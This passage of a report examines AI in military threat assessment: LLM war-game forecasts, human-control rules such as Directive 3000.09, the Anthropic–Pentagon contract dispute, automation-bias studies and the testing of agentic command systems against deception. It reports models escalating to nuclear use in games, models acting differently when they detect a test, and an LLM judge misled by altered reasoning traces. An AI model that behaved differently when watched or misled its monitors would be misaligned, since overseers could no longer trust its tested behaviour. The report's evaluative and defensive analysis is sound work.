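A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. Payne's models labelled each forecast as high, medium or low confidence. His accuracy table does not separate the forecasts by label, so it can't show whether high-confidence forecasts were more likely to be right.

Individual games give reason to doubt the models' predictions. Claude once wrote that GPT-5.2 had shown "100% reliability over 5 turns" and predicted another conventional assault, but GPT-5.2 then used a nuclear weapon. Five turns were very little evidence, since a rival that broke its word 45 per cent of the time would still keep it five times in a row about once in 20 attempts. A model's comments about uncertainty don't guarantee sound forecasts either. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 described its own forecasting weaknesses quite accurately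 but kept making the same errors.

A staff can learn how reliable a model's stated confidence is only by comparing its past warnings with what happened. In an invented example, one troop build-up in 20 leads to an attack and the rest are harmless exercises. The model reports "high confidence" of an attack before 80 per cent of the attacks and during 20 per cent of the exercises. The report is therefore four times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, but because attacks are rare, the probability of an attack after such a report is only about 17 per cent. An officer who took "high confidence" to mean 90 per cent would greatly overestimate the danger.

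### Objections to the simulations

One fair criticism of these games is that some reward escalation. In Payne's, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided most games. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight available concessions. But the rule does not account for the models' bad forecasts, because Payne compared them with what the rival did under the same rules.

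The prompts also affect the results. One of Payne's briefings told players that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won 75 per cent of the games with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. Rivera and colleagues argue that a real military would also give a model goals and background. This is a good reason to study the effect of prompts, but the rates of nuclear use in a game may not carry over to a real headquarters.

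Another possible source of escalation is the referee. In Rivera's experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each day's consequences, whichever model was playing. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways in which war games run with language models can fail. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states, gave their article the title *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out.*

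A model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences, but could not be sure that this made the models behave as they would outside a test. The lack of real stakes is a less serious problem, because Lamparth's human experts had none either, and a model would have none in an actual war.

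### Use by a command staff

Payne's games suggest that models can track a rival's promises and use the record to make forecasts that are often roughly right. But the rivals were other language models trained on largely similar text, so the games can't show whether a model would predict a human general as well, particularly one who knew the model was reading his announcements.

A staff could more safely use a model to write out the best innocent and hostile explanations, with the evidence for each, than to produce a single threat rating. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted something similar from American analysts in 1990. Writing out both explanations would also make a doubtful source easier to notice, because an officer could see which explanation depended on it. The benefit would disappear if the model produced more explanations than anyone could check. Slovic and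 Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

Matlin argues that war games run with language models should not inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. For now, he would use such games to stress-test models that might influence decisions. This is a sensible limit. In a useful next experiment, researchers would give a model pairs of intelligence files that differ only in whether one report is false, ask it for the probability of an attack, and compare its answers with those of experienced analysts.

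## Human control in rules and in experiments

Governments usually respond to the problem of unreliable threat assessments, whether from a language model or a radar, by promising that a person will make the final decision. They have put this promise into directives, joint statements and contracts, but they mean different things by it. Some rules cover only weapons, while others cover all military AI. Most don't specify how much the person must know before approving a strike.

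### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The military may build and use such a weapon if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will break off an attack, or request more input from an operator, if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended.

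Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by aiming at equipment, such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
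- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify under the second exemption, as long as its operators could still stop an engagement. It would still need testing and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon.

The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty code. It requires AI in a weapon to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and an approved weapon must be reviewed again if the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. But the aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive gives no number for these.

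The 2023 text revised a policy from 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the policy grew from 15 pages to 24 and that the revision turned a vague review into a usable procedure, without adding any major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the risks. It also cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or officials may have kept the reviews secret. When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

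### Software that only rates threats

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but it counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank selected targets. Whether the directive covers threat-rating software therefore depends on what system the software is part of.

| Software | Does Directive 3000.09 cover it? |
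|---|---|
| Threat ranking built into a missile battery or a ship's weapon system | Yes, but without senior review if an operator selects the targets |
| A command platform such as Maven | Unclear, and probably not unless it counts as part of a weapon system |
| Agents or language models that summarise intelligence for a commander | Probably not |

The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes a weapon's related equipment. A lawyer could argue that this covers a platform from which an officer can order a strike. That argument would be harder to make about Agent Network, whose programs scan intelligence and propose options.

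This boundary matters because deception usually takes effect before anyone selects a target. If a false track makes an airliner look like an attacker and an operator then selects it, the selection still meets the directive's condition for a semi-autonomous weapon. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) makes a similar point about generative AI, which can influence the use of force through planning and target identification even if the military does not buy it as a weapon.

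Software outside the directive must still follow the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which apply to all of the department's AI. They require well-defined uses, testing within those uses and staff who understand the technology. But they are much more general than the directive and don't require approval from three senior officials.

The directive also excludes cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them.

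### Pressure to change the directive

In May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He cited better technology, new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst was concerned that the military was connecting AI targeting to autonomous munitions faster than was foreseen when the directive was written. According to the Fudan analysis, the administration had asked to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

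Congress and the president then took partly different approaches. In June, the president ordered the military to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

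The committee's text is more specific than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central database would collect failures and near misses. The targeting records would be particularly useful after a deception, because investigators could trace the software's error to a particular input. The database would also include false alarms that a crew rejected without anyone being hurt, which otherwise tend to go uncounted.

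The committee approved the draft, but this did not make it law. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were working to deadlines for setting it up. A new command changes who organises and trains these forces, but it doesn't by itself change what human judgement requires.

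### British rules, the Red Cross and the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including decision-support software that the American weapons directive probably doesn't cover. Each part of the ministry must name senior officers responsible for AI and assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The 2022 British policy behind it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate levels", this phrase leaves officers room to judge what involvement a missile attack or a planned air strike requires, which will make it hard for outsiders to show that anyone has broken the policy.

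The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer limits, and since 2021 has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and the presence of civilians. According to the Fudan analysis, the organisation warned in a March 2026 position paper that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know in advance what it will strike, when or where. It accepts that the existing laws of war apply but thinks they leave some questions unanswered.

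The Red Cross's concern is partly about what the person activating an autonomous weapon can know, so it also applies to deception. An enemy can use decoys to influence which object the weapon attacks, and the person who activated it hours earlier can't take those decoys into account.

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first passed by 152 votes to 4 and the second, in 2024, by 166 to 3. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against. A separate resolution from December 2024 covers military AI in general, which includes decision support. It affirms that international law applies to military AI, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

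Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Their latest mandate was to settle on elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference scheduled for November 2026. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. Even an agreed text would need further negotiation and ratification before it became binding. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

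### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

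The American wording is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president, while the agreement with China covers only the decision. If software wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president then ordered a launch, the agreement with China would have been kept because a human controlled the decision. The American commitment might have been broken, depending on whether a person had checked the warning.

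Neither promise includes any means of verification, and any such means would probably expose secret command systems. The promises are still useful as a public standard. A government that automated a launch would be breaking its word, and officers could cite the promise when objecting to a plan.

The Senate committee's draft would turn part of the promise into law by banning autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft's ban also does not mention early warning. In 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

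### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest dispute over human control in 2026 was about a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had been the first to deploy a frontier AI model on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

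Amodei said publicly that he could not "in good conscience" agree. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the Pentagon's new contract language made almost no progress towards preventing either use. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of its technology in military contracts.

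The two sides appeared to agree about the weapons. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

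The disagreement was about who should be able to enforce the limit. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so a contract for all lawful uses would cover them. The Pentagon can revise or waive its own directive, but it can't change a contract without the other party's consent. For Anthropic, a limit written into the contract therefore gives more protection than a statement of what the military currently wants.

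The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a software company's management, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. If every supplier set its own conditions, officers would have to keep track of several sets of rules. The company replies that it announced its limits beforehand, so the military could have planned around them or bought a different model.

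The courts have disagreed too. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of two related cases. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no specific reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in the other case by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute gave the Pentagon enough evidence that the model could be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

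On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. Both cases concern the government's powers, so neither will settle whether a language model can safely choose targets.

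Other companies accepted weaker terms. According to the Fudan analysis, which cites press reports, Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google can't veto a lawful military decision. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, which reduces each company's influence.

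Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would have had little effect on threat assessment, because commanders used Claude in the Maven Smart System to list and rank possible targets for people to approve. Under both sides' positions, human control of this use depends on how well people review the targets before approving them.

### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far people follow advice from a machine. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was. The US Air Force's basic-research office supported the work. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review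 under Directive 3000.09.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Participants relied more on help when the task was hard, and their reliance also depended on how the adviser's competence was described.

A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust software too much. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign them to training. People who learn about AI may differ from others in many ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that a course would have this effect. The participants were also ordinary adults who faced no danger and had no training in air defence.

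The aircraft task tested whether people followed advice. It did not include an enemy trying to mislead the participants or the AI, so it did not test whether people could discover that someone had corrupted the source of the advice.

A smaller set of experiments came closer to this problem. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University asked more than 500 people to play drone operators. Each participant briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot or an on-screen AI gave an opinion, and the participant could reconsider. The US Air Force's research office also funded this study.

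The AI's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this. They first answered from their own observation, so they had evidence independent of the AI. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answers in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

The experiment tested random advice, not deliberate deception. The participants also had poor evidence because they saw the pictures only briefly, and it is reasonable to follow a confident adviser who seems competent when memory is weak. Still, the experiment shows that bad advice can easily override people's own judgement when they have no record of the adviser's mistakes.

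### Ten plans in ten seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI advice with military staff in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In Las Vegas in 2025, battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to problems as they arise, worked through simulated situations. Companies and an Air Force team supplied the software. The Air Force, which wants to buy such software, ran the trials and published the results.

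Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described a comparison in which the software produced ten possible plans in about ten seconds, while the officers took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Claude said that not all the software's plans would have worked, because some failed to allow for details such as which sensors can be used in a given kind of weather.

In another, much more favourable Air Force account of the series, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the officers' plans, which took about 19 minutes. The two accounts may describe different software or different problems. The second also compares the best of several programs with the officers as a group. Because the best result in any contest is partly due to luck, a fairer test would run the winning software again on new problems.

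Even at the 97 per cent figure, an officer would still need to check the plans. If errors are independent, about a quarter of ten-plan sets would contain at least one bad plan. Spending a minute on each plan would take ten minutes, which is most of the time saved in making them. If the officer checked only the top-ranked plan, he would finish in about a minute but would depend on the software's ranking.

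The officers' low score raises another doubt about human review. People whose own plans fail half the time may not be good at spotting a machine's few bad ones, although checking a plan is often easier than making one. The published figures compare software with people and do not show how many bad plans the officers approved.

They also don't show how either performed when the picture was false. The published scores don't include spoofed tracks or decoys. Software that matches weapons to targets could produce ten plans for attacking a ship that doesn't exist, and each would count as tactically valid if nobody checked whether the ship was real.

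### What a person's approval is worth

The case for requiring a named officer's approval is that software can make strange mistakes that a person would recognise at once, and that the officer can be held to account afterwards. According to the Fudan analysis, this requires adequate information, enough time, a genuine power of veto and records that others can check. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An officer who approves a strike supplies only the decision, so control can fail because of false sensor data or a late intervention even if he reasons perfectly.

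The **time** available for checking depends more on the target than on the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while the school in Minab, which analysts could have examined, was a fixed building. The Air Force trials show that software can save a lot of time, but they don't show whether commanders would use that time to check targets or to strike more of them.

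Human review is more valuable when the reviewer has independent evidence. In an invented example, a reviewer with a separate source of information corrects 60 per cent of the software's errors but wrongly overturns 4 per cent of its correct classifications. A reviewer who sees only the software's output can't tell errors from correct classifications and overturns 4 per cent of each.

| Situation | Errors by the software alone | Errors after human review |
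|---|---|---|
| No deception, separate evidence | 5 | 5.8 |
| Successful deception, separate evidence | 50 | 22 |
| Successful deception, no separate evidence | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, the reviewer corrects three errors but adds almost four, so a trial under these conditions would suggest removing him. In the second row, the same reviewer prevents more than half of the errors. None of the experiments above included deception, so they can't show how much human review helps in the situation where it might help most, or how often an enemy would also fool the reviewer's separate source.

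**Knowing when the system fails** is more useful to an officer facing deception than knowing about AI in general, which Horowitz and Kahn found has an uneven effect on trust. The officer needs to know, for example, that a civil transponder reply is easy to fake or that the software has never been tested on snow. A good record may mislead him, because an enemy has reason to wait for an important attack before deceiving the software. Petrov's doubts were useful because he knew particular reasons why his system's alarm might be wrong.

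**Freedom to refuse** requires both a way to stop the weapon, which the Senate draft would mandate, and an officer who believes he can use it without ruining his career. After two incidents in the Gulf, other American captains could easily have concluded that firing was the safer choice for their careers. The navy removed the captain of the *Stark*, who did not fire, from command. The captain of the *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner, completed his tour and later received a medal for his service in command, though not for the shootdown.

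Participants in a survey or laboratory don't face these pressures, so the experiments provide little evidence about this last condition. An army could learn more by recording how often its officers reject the software's advice and what happens to those officers afterwards. A rejection rate near zero could mean either that review had failed or that the software was very accurate. To tell which, the army would need to insert known errors and count how many the officers caught.

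### The cost of waiting

Slower human judgement can also lead to deaths. Thirty-seven sailors died on the *Stark* after its captain misjudged a real attacker, and a crew that stops to verify each incoming missile may be hit before it finishes. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks from senior review.

Whether a check is worth its delay depends on how likely the object is to be hostile. Suppose that a check prevents half of all mistaken shots but lets one real attacker in 20 get through, and that a missed attacker does five times as much harm as a mistaken shot. If p is the probability that the object is hostile, the check does more good than harm when:

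0.5 × (1 − p) > 0.05 × 5 × p

On these figures, checking is worthwhile when p, the probability that the object is hostile, is below two-thirds. A crew should therefore check an aircraft that is 40 per cent likely to be hostile, but fire at once on an object that is 95 per cent likely to be an incoming missile. Waiting an hour to check a building may let no attacker through, in which case the check is worthwhile at any probability short of certainty.

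When sensors may be deceived, the calculation has a weakness, because the value of p usually comes from the same software that the check is supposed to test. If spoofed data makes a friendly aircraft look 95 per cent likely to be a missile, a crew following the rule would skip the one step that might have revealed the mistake. A commander can reduce this danger by deciding in advance when to allow automatic fire, using information from sources other than the battery's own screen, such as whether friendly aircraft are due to return through the area.

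## Testing systems that an enemy will try to fool

Test and evaluation means gathering and judging evidence on whether a system performs as required. Testers usually run the system in a sample of the conditions they expect and assume it will do about as well in similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for rain or sensor noise, but an enemy looks for the conditions the testers left out.

In the simulated radar attacks by Lemeire and colleagues, reflectors fooled the image-recognition model about nine times as often when software chose their positions as when they were placed at random. A tester who tried only random positions would have reported that the model was fairly reliable.

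### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a navy runs its threat-rating software through 300 independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

This is just under 5 per cent, so the navy can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. It can estimate this limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, the navy would need about 3,000 clean trials.

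The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the software always fails on one combination of height, speed and transponder code, which comes up by chance in one trial in 1,000. There is a 74 per cent chance that 300 random trials will miss it. This fault would hardly matter in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers the combination can use it to make the software fail in every attack.

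### From single components to an opposing team

No single kind of test can deal with this, so a sound programme combines several:

1. Engineers test each component separately. They might give an image-recognition model clear pictures first, then blurred and deliberately altered ones.
2. They run the whole system in simulation, which is cheap enough for thousands of trials but includes only the deceptions that somebody thought to program.
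3. They connect the real equipment and test the links between its parts. The American false alarms of June 1980 came from such a link, not from the sensors.
4. They hold field trials against an opposing team that tries to fool the system and changes its methods when one fails.
5. After the system enters service, they monitor its performance.
6. They test it again after an update, because results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

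Field trials come closest to war, since the opposing team searches for weaknesses as an enemy would. DARPA's SABER programme attempts to do this for battlefield AI. If the team finds no weakness, a wartime enemy still might, since it may have more people and several years to look. The team should also keep some of its tricks from the developers, who might otherwise train the software to recognise only those tricks.

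Tests help only if someone acts on the results. The encrypted IFF system that failed to protect the British Tornado in 2003 had performed badly in many earlier exercises.

### What the official guidance asks for

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the public guidance. The researchers, who worked with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 practices. They counted as a practice any test, measure or required procedure that a document described in enough detail.

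Under these practices, testers should examine accuracy, speed, cost, resistance to degraded or hostile inputs, consistency over time, differences between operating conditions, security, safety and how well people work with the system. Britain's Ministry of Defence treats testing as a way to understand and improve a system as well as to show that it is safe and fit for purpose. The review also uses NATO measures of effective command, including the quality of the information commanders receive.

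Official policies increasingly provide for evaluation throughout a system's life. The Pentagon has promised this for Agent Network, and Directive 3000.09 requires new reviews of autonomous weapons in some cases. The written guidance therefore already covers most of the programme above, but Richard and colleagues ask whether its methods still work when the system being tested is an AI agent.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

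An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system. Its claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, its evidence is what testers observed, and its argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

For example, a navy might claim that its software correctly identifies 95 per cent of aircraft even when an enemy is forging transponder replies. Its evidence might be 300 trials with forged replies. In its argument, the navy would have to explain why the forgeries in the trials resemble those an enemy would use. Without that explanation, the trials would give little reason to believe the claim.

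Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind established test methods and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them. The assumptions fall into four groups.

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to design tests for it. They assume that they can divide its behaviour into types, that they know what inputs it will receive, and that its connections to other systems are fixed. These assumptions may not hold for an agent, which invents courses of action, looks up its own information and may gain new tools after testing. In one example from the review, an agent proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit, and the other is protecting the main attacking force, which would be left exposed an hour before its attack. A tester who classifies both moves as "reassign a unit" might test only the harmless one.

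Stability means that the system stays the same from one trial to the next. Testers assume that repeated trials are independent, that old results remain valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. An agent with a memory can break all three assumptions. Suppose the navy ran its 300 clean trials in 30 sessions of ten, and the agent's memory made all ten trials in a session succeed or fail together. The navy would then have only 30 independent results, which support a failure rate below about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

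Composability means that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. But if one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance, each plan can be sound on its own while assuming a different timetable. The review also cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. The experiment is good evidence that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, although it did not test a military system.

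A system is supervisable if its operator understands it and has the authority and time to stop it. The experiments on operators already give reasons to doubt that simpler software meets this standard. With AI agents, the number of recommendations an officer has to check may depend on how fast the software produces them, and the pace is likely to be highest when the officer has the least time to check.

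### An agent that chooses its sensors

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships, which is their shared map of everything around them. The agent combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it finds a gap, it decides which source could best fill it and sends a query. It also carries the picture over from one watch to the next, so the officers coming on duty don't have to start again.

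The agent partly grades its own evidence, because it looks for more information only where it judges the picture incomplete. Suppose an enemy warship broadcasts a tanker's identity. If the agent accepts that identity, it finds no gap and does not ask a patrol aircraft to look. A score based on the agent's own list of gaps would then show an almost complete picture.

In an exercise, testers know where every ship is, so they can check the agent's picture against the true positions. Nobody has that information in real operations, but a navy could still send out a few of its own vessels under false identities and count how many the agent caught, much like the bait tasks in the DASH simulation.

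The agent's choice of sources also makes test results hard to interpret. In an invented example, testers run 100 trials with a warship posing as a tanker:

| What the agent did | Trials | Warship accepted as a tanker | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the patrol aircraft | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Did not ask | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All trials | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The overall error rate of 12 per cent depends on how often the agent requests the aircraft. An enemy could raise the rate towards 40 per cent by using a more convincing disguise or by luring the aircraft away with a decoy, which a report giving only the overall figure would not show.

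Richard and colleagues recommend recording where each input came from and when the agent received it. Testers could build the table above from those records, but it would not prove that the aircraft made the difference, because the 20 trials without it might have had the best disguises. Testers could find out by randomly choosing the trials in which the aircraft is available.

The agent in the scenario can also mislead officers without any enemy deception, because it stores its inferences together with its observations and does not mark which are which. Suppose that at two in the morning it infers from a contact's slow speed that the contact is a fishing boat. At eight, the new officer sees a fishing boat on the map, with no sign that this was a guess. An enemy who knew about this flaw could sail slowly through the night watch so that the morning officer would see its ship recorded as a fishing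 boat.

The stored guess will influence what the agent does next, so the agent now differs from the one that passed the tests. The usual rules do not require a retest, because nobody has changed the software. Clearing the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested version, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

### Ten narrower claims

The review concludes that public test methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

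| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and operating conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions | An enemy can change the conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | Review is slow and expensive |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Rules enforced whenever the agent uses a tool | A commander's intent is hard to turn into exact rules |
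| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide serious instability |
| Testers can find what caused a change | Replays and controlled changes to the memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tests of whether the agent discards outdated facts | Harm may come before every copy is corrected |
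| Results for single agents hold for the group, or testers can measure the difference | The same scenarios run with agents organised in different ways | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Testers can examine the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The messages have no fixed format |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Deliberately inserted faults | A false message can look perfectly normal |
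| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the group | Monitoring of how the agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The first claim is based on how developers test driverless cars. They state the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and test it within those limits. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder in war, where the conditions are contested. A navy can specify "open sea, daylight, two working radars" but not what the enemy will try.

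Enforced rules look more promising against deception, because some of them work even when the agent's picture of the situation is false. A navy could block any recommendation to fire on a contact identified only by its own broadcast. But a rule about when to fire doesn't help when the agent has rated a real threat harmless, as with the warship posing as a tanker.

Reviewing thousands of recorded runs by hand would be slow, so testers may use another language model as a judge. The review cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence the agent's output might therefore fool the judge too. The review recommends using such judges to sort results and decide what people should look at first, but advises against relying on them for certification.

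### What the review can support

Richard and colleagues based their conclusion that agents weaken all eight assumptions on reasoning about how agents and test methods work. They did not test an agent, so they can't estimate how often the methods would give a wrong answer or which assumption matters most. Their reasoning is convincing for an agent's memory and its choice of sources, where it is easy to see how a specific test would mislead. The size of these effects on a real ship is less certain.

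The review relied on public documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews with experts found through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may deal with others in ways nobody has written down. Many of the proposed methods come from recent research outside the military, and nobody has validated them for command and control. The review names supervisability as a problem but leaves assessing possible solutions to future work.

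The review excludes simpler software, such as the navy's threat-rating algorithm or a model that only labels pictures. Established tests suit those systems better, though an enemy can still search for conditions the tests didn't cover.

Ordinary tests are still useful for finding faults, even in agents. If the agent accepts a forged identity in a trial, the navy has found a real fault. The weakened assumptions matter mostly when the agent passes and the navy wants to conclude that it will do as well in war.

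### Monitoring and retesting

Because an agent can change in service, Richard and colleagues want the decision to use it to be reviewed continually. Test results would have an expiry date, and a named person or office would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

To set a baseline for monitoring, testers run the agent many times on the same task from the same starting point and measure how much its behaviour normally varies. They then look for larger changes once the agent is in service. Some monitors keep adjusting the baseline to recent behaviour, so they detect sudden changes well but slow ones poorly. The tracking filter had the same weakness against a slowly drifting position.

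For a fixed comparison, the navy could keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, and regularly give the copy a sample of the live data. If the copy and the working agent began to rate the same contacts differently, something in the working agent's memory might be responsible. The difference would not show which was right, since the working agent may have learned something useful.

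Both methods detect changes in the agent, but a deception can succeed without changing the agent's behaviour, because the agent processes false data exactly as it would process genuine data. The frozen copy would accept the false tanker too. A navy therefore also has to compare old identifications with what the ships turned out to be.

Testers should retest the group of agents whenever it changes, even if each new member has passed its own tests. But a full round of tests after every small update would be too slow. The review suggests borrowing methods from other industries, such as American medical regulators' practice of approving a limited range of changes in advance. That could work for a new map format, but it would be riskier for a new image-recognition model, which may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

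### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

This kind of testing needs experienced people who don't answer to the programme they assess. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does much of that work. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

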